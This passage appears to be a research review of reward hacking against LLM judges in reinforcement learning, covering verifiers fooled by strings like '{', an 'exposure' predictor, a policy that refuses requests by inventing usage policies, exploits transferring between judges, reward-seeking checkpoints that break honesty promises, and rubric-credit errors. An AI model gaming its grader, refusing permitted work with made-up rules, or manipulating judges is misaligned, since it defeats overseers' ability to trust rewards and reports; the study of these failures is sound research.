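To fix this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task. They labelled these fragments as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. The resulting judge accepted the ten test strings 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them were among the added fragments. It agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

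Much of this improvement came from the ordinary data. A judge trained on the 160,000 graded answers alone had an average rate of 1.1%, down from 12.6% for the original model. Adding the fragments mainly reduced the errors that remained. For example, the rate for "Thought process:" on one question set fell from 11% to 2%. Zhao and colleagues do not report training a policy against the repaired judge. The low rates were measured on a fixed list of strings, and a policy under training might find others that the judge accepts.

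### The more accurate verifier was easier to exploit

The lone "{" comes from experiments in *From Accuracy to Robustness* by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. A rule-based program checked each answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier rechecked those the program rejected.

They compared an off-the-shelf verifier, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a version they had fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate on answers the program had rejected. It recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

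With the off-the-shelf verifier, the policy's average on six maths tests reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the rule-based program alone. With the fine-tuned verifier, the average peaked at 55.6. After about 450 training steps, the reward in that run rose sharply, while the success rate measured by GPT-4o, the gold scorer, later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long random strings. In one case the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's whole answer was "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier treated this as the set {0.3} and judged the two equivalent.

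Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers directly on 13 kinds of worthless answer. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 18.8% on average and the off-the-shelf one 12.3%. The off-the-shelf verifier accepted 23.6% of empty symbols, but the policy had not exploited this, and they suggest that their policies were not strong enough to do so. xVerify, a fine-tuned verifier that gives a verdict without reasoning, did better. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted only 0.4% of the worthless answers, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

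In tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of worthless answers, compared with 66.8% in tests by Zhao and colleagues. The two groups used different strings, but the difference in prompts probably matters more. Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for general-purpose judges and told them to reject nonsensical answers. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to measure it again.

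### How often the policy finds the error

Judge errors that a policy can learn to trigger do much more damage to training than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one of the studies, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the policy still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% without the flips.

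Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which of these errors a policy will exploit first. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore calculate a pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded responses with that pattern per training step, by multiplying the policy's rate of producing the pattern, the judge's false-positive rate for it, and the number of responses in a step.

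Suppose each step has 256 responses. Pattern A makes up 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Pattern B makes up 0.5%, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

exposure of A = 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1

exposure of B = 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 1.2

The policy should exploit A first, even though the judge is more likely to accept B.

Some earlier evidence for this idea comes from a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi. The harm from a planted error tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it earned. An error that rewarded the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

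### Testing exposure in 36 runs

Lyu and colleagues took 13 patterns from Huang and colleagues and a 14th, reasoning openers, from Zhao and colleagues. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted a typical string for each pattern across 471 maths problems. The judges included the two verifiers that Huang and colleagues had compared and a small version of xVerify. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer judge released in 2026, rejected almost all the other strings but accepted "{" on 85% of the problems.

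The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. They made three starting policies this way. Each pattern took up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third, and the order varied between patterns. This separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how readily the judge accepted it. They took 4,000 samples from each starting policy on each set of training problems to measure how often it actually produced each pattern.

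They trained the policies with GRPO for 300 steps, with no KL penalty and the judge's verdict as the only reward. A rule-based checker determined which answers were actually correct. Every ten steps, they tested the policy on 200 outputs. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four core judges, nine used three judges held back to test whether the result generalised, and three were controls without any planted strings. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest production rate in only two.

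Lyu and colleagues also used the AUROC to test how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the rest in the core runs. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 |
| Policy's production rate alone | 0.847 |
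| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers (lower accuracy taken as riskier) | 0.379 |

Exposure is only slightly ahead of the false-positive rate here, probably because the judges almost never accepted many of the patterns, and both measures rank those patterns near the bottom. Predicting which pattern is exploited first is a harder test, and exposure led 12 to 6 on it. The result for accuracy is below 0.5 because exploitation was, if anything, more common with the more accurate judges.

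The study also offers a better explanation of the result that puzzled Huang and colleagues. Their fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the off-the-shelf one accepted them on 13% and 37%. The policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the off-the-shelf one in one of three. Each pair of runs started from the same policy, so policy strength can't explain the difference.

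### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues did ten more runs to test predictions they had recorded in advance. In six of these runs, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure favored one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the production rate favored the other. Each pair had two runs, and the table gives a range where their results differed.

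| Judge | Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Both runs |
| | Vague justification | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | Neither |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Both runs |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | Neither |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Vague justification | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Both runs |
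| | Fake system notice | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | Neither |

A claim of authority is an answer such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." A vague justification asserts that the answer is correct and mentions unspecified theorems. These two patterns closely resemble the worked example, and the policy did exploit the one the judge accepted less often. Lyu and colleagues trained only starting policies in which the highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the second highest, so these runs don't show how well exposure works when the top two are closer.

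In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern, imitating a software patch. Exposure correctly identified the pattern that was exploited first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that had taken over in the original run, another pattern took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began at a step number of about 280 divided by the exposure, which would be around step 90 for pattern A in the worked example. For all nine correct predictions, exploitation began within the 90% range recorded beforehand, although in the six runs with two planted patterns it began earlier than the middle of the range.

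### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The 12 runs that showed exploitation all used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No run on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, showed exploitation, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO's group comparison explains much of this. When a judge accepts a fraction q of the eight responses to a prompt, the group's mean reward is q. Using the sample standard deviation, each accepted response gets the advantage

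√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

An accepted response gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, and about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. A worthless answer to a hard problem is often the only accepted response in its group, so it gets a large advantage. On an easy problem, the judge also accepts several correct answers, so the worthless one gets a smaller advantage. Early in training, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

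Rejected copies of a pattern count against it too. If the judge accepts the pattern with probability F, its average advantage is approximately

(F − q)/√(q(1 − q))

Training therefore reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems, so a pattern with a 60% false-positive rate had an average advantage of about 1. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67% of responses, so the same pattern would have done slightly worse than an ordinary attempt. Including this effect in the score raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993. The effect also fits the one failed prediction, in which the pattern expected to win had a false-positive rate of 30%, only slightly above the judge's overall acceptance rate of 26%.

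The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two datasets, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of difficulty. But the difference in advantage remained when Lyu and colleagues looked only at problems from one dataset.

### What exposure leaves out

Exposure is measured on the starting policy, so it is a weak guide to what happens after the first takeover. In three of the four runs where exposure disagreed with the false-positive rate, the other planted pattern later replaced the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance approaches that pattern's false-positive rate. Another pattern can then gain only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it. The false-positive rate is therefore a better guide to which pattern could eventually win.

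A bigger limitation is that the experiments needed planted strings. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, and no pattern in the main runs spread rapidly at an exposure below 1.92. The three control runs, which used the most vulnerable judge, showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The results therefore show which pattern becomes dominant when a policy can already produce several, but not how a policy first comes to produce them.

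Other policies have learned such patterns without anyone planting them. The run that ended in "Thought Process:" is one example, and Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with 7 billion parameters that produced 8,192 responses per step, 32 times as many as in the exposure study. The larger number of responses gave rare patterns far more chances to appear, which may be why exploitation emerged naturally in their experiments.

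Lyu and colleagues tested one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems with whole-number answers and patterns known in advance. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from just three policies, so they are not 12 independent confirmations.

Comparing different training set-ups is harder than ranking patterns within one run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on coding problems that left room for cheating. Policies that cheated more often at the start did not always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of samples per problem all changed the timing. A low initial rate of cheating is therefore weak evidence that a planned run will be safe. These findings are compatible with the success of exposure, because patterns within a single run share all those settings.

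### A format that passed for a correct answer

A policy can also exploit a reference-based judge with complete, plausible answers. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes an accidental case from 16 GRPO runs, which combined four models with four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with GPT-4o comparing its answers with the references. The policy's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a held-out set of short factual questions, stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then rose to about 95%. The other 15 runs looked normal.

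The questions were new to the policy, but GPT-4o was still the judge, so Su also checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. In a sample of 150 answers from the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% as correct, but only 6.7% of the 150 passed this check. For the original model, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%, so there was no sign that the policy had learned more facts. Su's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the answers GPT-4o marked as correct, but in the detailed results that share is about 15%. Su doesn't explain why the sample's 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

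In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that detecting such errors requires information from outside the training record. If a judge accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, its verdicts, the policy's responses and everything calculated from them look exactly as they would if all the accepted answers were correct. No monitor using only this record can tell the two situations apart. Su's word match was crude, but it supplied information from outside the record.

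The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and invented "Key context" sections. To test whether this format affected the judge's scores, Su had GPT-4o rewrite answers with more structure but the same content. This raised the judged accuracy of the other models by 7 to 13 percentage points. The exploiting policy's accuracy rose by 10 points on SimpleQA but fell by 4 on HotpotQA. Format may not account for the whole increase, because GPT-4o could have added some correct facts and Su reports no word match for the rewritten answers.

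Headings appear in more answers than "{" does. Up to 22% of the answers from the other models already had them, so even a modest bias toward headings in the judge would have rewarded many responses from the start.

Su replaced the long grading prompt, full of examples and special cases, with a five-line instruction to judge whether the two answers meant the same thing. Many later runs have shown no reward hacking. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because only one of the 16 original runs had exploited the old prompt, and the new judge also does the evaluation.

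## Invented refusals that won over reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) evaluated policies on open-ended requests, which have no reference answer, using a different and stronger judge than the one that trained them. One policy earned high scores from the stronger judge while refusing to do what users asked, so this safeguard can fail.

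The study, by researchers at Meta and Yale University, follows the proxy–gold design of Gao and colleagues. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It gave responses whole-number scores from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to imitate it.

They made two kinds of judge. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score, a process called distillation. They then went through a round of GRPO. If the gold judge's score was s and the small judge predicted ŝ, the small judge received

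reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

A prediction that is one point off earns 0.99, one that is three points off earns 0.89, and an invalid score earns −1. This second stage mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% of the total to under 1%.

The finished judges supplied the rewards for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

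Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the training judge's maximum score of 9 while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores fell later and generally peaked higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried with that judge.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum, but their gold scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Gold scores for policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge eventually fell, though less severely than for those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

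### What the successful policy wrote

By the gold scores alone, the larger reasoning judges would seem to have solved the problem. Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

In the main example, a user asks for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy refuses, claiming that the platform forbids such writing. It then adds a marker that makes the response look finished, a note praising the refusal, and an invented usage policy that bans exactly what the user requested. The policy used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 outputs examined.

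The gold judge gave the refusal a 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the invented ban as a real rule and concluded that refusing was correct. It also stated that the response contained nothing adversarial, although its instructions told it to check. Trial runs had already produced responses written to manipulate the judge, so the prompt warned about them and marked where each response began and ended. Liu and colleagues changed the prompt several more times, sometimes to counter this specific trick, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect it.

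A polite refusal may get a perfect score more easily than an essay, which can be dull, inaccurate or too short. Once the judge believes that the request breaks a rule, the refusal has few visible faults.

The same Llama policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The table gives scores adjusted for style, and the baseline would score 50%. The "pairwise" policy comes from a later experiment described below.

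| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, 4B scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

The hard prompts are mostly technical questions, and refusing them worked less well. The two Qwen policies did worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. The detailed evidence of invented refusals comes from the Llama policy, so it is less clear how the Qwen policies earned their high gold scores.

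Counting refusals of harmless requests would have exposed the Llama policy immediately, but someone would have had to suspect refusals first, and the count would miss other strategies. Timing also matters, because a run that stopped at step 600 would have ended before the sharp rise in gold scores.

### Agreement barely separated the judges

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 test examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

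| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled, medium reasoning effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, distilled, low reasoning effort | 79.88 | Severe reward hacking |
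| 8B, reasoning learned by RL only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned by RL only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |

A judge's agreement score did not reliably predict how the policy trained with it would fare. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored only 1.5 points below the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and above the 4-billion-parameter one. Three of the reasoning judges had agreement scores within 0.05 points of each other, yet their policies fared very differently. The test responses came from existing models, which presumably rarely invented usage policies.

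The judge with the highest agreement used rubrics. For each prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria, which the judge received both during its own training and when scoring the policy. The rubrics raised an untrained Qwen3-14B's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but they added only about two points after fine-tuning and did not stop the reward hacking.

Longer reasoning helped. The low-effort judge wrote an average of 43 tokens before scoring, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982. But judges that learned to reason through RL without copying the gold judge's reasoning still produced the familiar rise and fall, so length alone can't explain the results. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential.

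It is less clear what distillation was essential for, given what the Llama policy wrote. Distillation may have copied the gold judge's errors along with its good judgement, so that a trick that worked on the distilled judge also worked on the gold judge. The other judges would have had more errors that the gold judge didn't share, so when policies exploited those errors, the gold judge's scores revealed the problem. On this reading, policies trained against either kind of judge hacked their rewards, but the gold judge could detect it only in those trained against the other judges.

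This could also explain an apparent conflict with Raychev and colleagues, who found that verdict-only judges often trained better policies than reasoning judges. Their gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, whereas gpt-oss-120b reasons. In both studies, the judges built most like the gold judge tended to train the policies with the highest gold scores.

### A different trick for comparisons

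Liu and colleagues also trained judges that compare two responses instead of scoring one. A response's reward was the share of the other responses in its GRPO group that it beat. This took about six times as long, so they tried it only with 8-billion-parameter judges and the Llama policy.

The reasoning version of the judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the non-reasoning version on 90.0%. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge again hacked its reward, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge did well under the gold judge.

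The second policy instead learned to write responses with false signs that the text had ended, repeated self-praise, and extra requirements presented as part of the user's request. Its responses met these requirements, but competing responses often would not, because they were written without knowledge of them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the additions as what the user actually wanted. This policy scored close to o3 on both parts of Arena-Hard, and without the style adjustment it scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts.

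### How exploits transfer between judges

OpenAI developed both judges that these policies fooled outside training, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the judges' shared weakness might reflect similar training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested judges from several developers on simpler problems from primary-school arithmetic.

Qwen3-4B answered the problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The policy had to answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed near 20%.

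Zhou showed the same answers to judges that had not been used in the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |

All the judges were already lenient before the policy was trained, but training made its wrong answers more persuasive to every judge, including those from Google and Meta. The Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama judges all accepted the same 581 of the trained policy's wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent.

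These answers were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes, and contained no fake notices or strange symbols. When Zhou instead rewarded the policy only for answers that all three judges accepted, an outside judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Requiring a policy to satisfy several judges at once may push it towards the errors they share.

Some exploits are specific to one judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on similar problems against Qwen2.5 judges of three sizes. The larger judges were harder to fool. With the smaller policy, the false-positive rate rose by 98% of the maximum possible increase for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 82% for the 3-billion judge and 37% for the 7-billion one.

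Wang then gave the successful wrong answers to a Llama judge. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges achieved 7% to 36% of the maximum possible increase. However, some of the answers from the runs with the largest judge were correct, and the answer checker had misread them. A better judge may therefore be harder to exploit, but the exploits that remain may be more likely to work on other judges.

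Models share errors even when no policy is exploiting them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated less accurate models by accepting wrong answers that matched their own. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on deciding how one sentence relates to another, and compared their verdicts with 100 human annotations per item. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel.

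A standard formula shows why adding judges helps so little. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

For problems with definite answers, Zhou found a more effective remedy, which is to make the judge write down its own final answer before making any comparison. Qwen3-4B then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. When it was told only to recompute the solution before judging, it accepted 71.9%. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem. On coding tasks, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse.

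It also depends on having an exact answer to compare. Arena-Hard instructs the judge to write its own answer first on hard prompts, but the Llama policy trained with the pairwise judge still scored 86.2% on those prompts.

### Do policies look for what the grader wants?

The Llama policy could have arrived at its invented refusals by trial and error alone. A more capable policy might infer what its grader rewards and use that to reach an exploit without first finding it by chance.

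In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for this tendency in OpenAI models. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can hack rewards without doing this, for example through a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests.

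Some models discuss their graders openly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a user asking a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt suggests that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. Such examples are some evidence of reward-seeking, but a model can also act on a belief it never mentions, or recognise the situation as a test and choose what it thinks the testers want.

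Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described what different parties preferred. The documents never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

Teaching a model only about the grader would be ambiguous. If it learned that the grader favours a certain coding style, it might adopt that style because it assumed users liked it too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers style f while another party, such as users, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. They then measured

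gap = (how often the first copy uses f) − (how often the second copy uses f)

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader over the other party. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suggest that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

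They then tested four checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gaps in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another experiment made honesty conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

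| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the second belief, the first roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at a similar rate before the fine-tuning, so most of this difference arose because it broke the promise less often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

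This is fairly strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about grading. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because it comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. The fine-tuning could also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, but found that none adequately explained it.

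They also measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks they could pass by altering the tests. For one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek rewards faster than Kimi had. Both models earned their rewards from unit tests, so it is uncertain whether training on an LLM judge's scores would have the same effect.

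## Rubric rewards in medicine and science

Unit tests give a coding policy an exact target, but medical advice and scientific explanations have no equivalent. For these, developers often write a *rubric* for each prompt, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have an LLM judge decide which of them a response meets. Liu and colleagues gave rubrics to judges that still chose one overall score. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the verdicts on the criteria add up to the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

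reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule differs by region. A rubric might give 5 points for asking where the patient lives, 3 for stating a typical interval and 2 for not inventing a guideline. A response that asks for the location and invents nothing, but gives no interval, earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A response that only remarks that guidelines vary by region should earn 0.2, for not inventing a guideline. If the judge counts that remark as asking where the patient lives, the response also earns 0.7.

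The weights are invented, but *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) reports a judge making exactly this mistake and notes that one such error can reverse the sign of a response's GRPO advantage. If the other responses to the stent question score 0.5 on average, training should make the vague response less likely, but the mistaken credit makes it more likely.

### Two verifiers and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, studied how often such errors drive training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large machine-generated collection. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and another used gpt-oss-120b as a strong one.

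A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics but was not used in training. On the untrained policy's responses, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were giving credit for criteria that the responses didn't meet.

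Reference judges can also be fooled, as the invented refusals showed, so the researchers compared all five models with human experts on about 3,200 graded criteria per subject. They used macro-F1, an agreement score that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong verifier 80, and the weak verifier 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since the strong verifier agreed with the experts about as closely as the panel members did, some of its disagreements with the panel may be the panel's mistakes.

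### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can reflect better answers, more verifier errors or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and picked out the criteria that the verifier had rejected at the earlier checkpoint and accepted at the later one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these that the whole panel rejects:

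exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If ten criteria of equal weight gain credit and all three panel models reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion doesn't count as an error if even one panel model accepts it, so the rate is a conservative estimate.

| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
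|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's reward kept rising. This stall may explain part of the rise in the exploitation rate, because when real improvements become rare, errors make up a larger share of new credits even if the number of errors doesn't grow.

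Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316. Neither result would count as reward hacking under the strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires a policy to end up worse than it started.

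The problem also appeared in larger policies. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, though each setting had only one run.

### How verifiers give undeserved credit

The four main runs produced 53,447 cases in which the verifier marked a criterion as met but the whole panel marked it as unmet. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the error in each case and a smaller model sort the descriptions, which fell into three types. The examples below illustrate each type using a criterion that requires the response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

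| Failure | Share of cases | A response that might get undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | It mentions the rise in plasma but not the dilution |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | It says that pregnancy changes blood test results, and the verifier fills in the reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | It discusses anaemia in pregnancy, a related topic |

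The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type of error barely differed between verifiers, between subjects or over the course of training. The grading prompt told both verifiers to credit a criterion only if the response met all of it, but this did not prevent these errors.

Fan and Yoon tested more directly whether credit depends on content. They took 1,000 responses that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some of the original credits were probably wrong, so those responses had little relevant content to delete. To address the problem,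 Fan and Yoon have the judge score whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and count only the lowest of the three scores.

### Does a better verifier train a better policy?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared verifiers of very different quality and found that the better ones trained better policies. The relationship is weaker among verifiers of similar quality. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial rubrics with a dozen different verifiers, then used three frontier models as reference judges to grade the results. On HealthBench, gpt-oss-20b agreed with the reference judges more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with gpt-oss-20b scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok.

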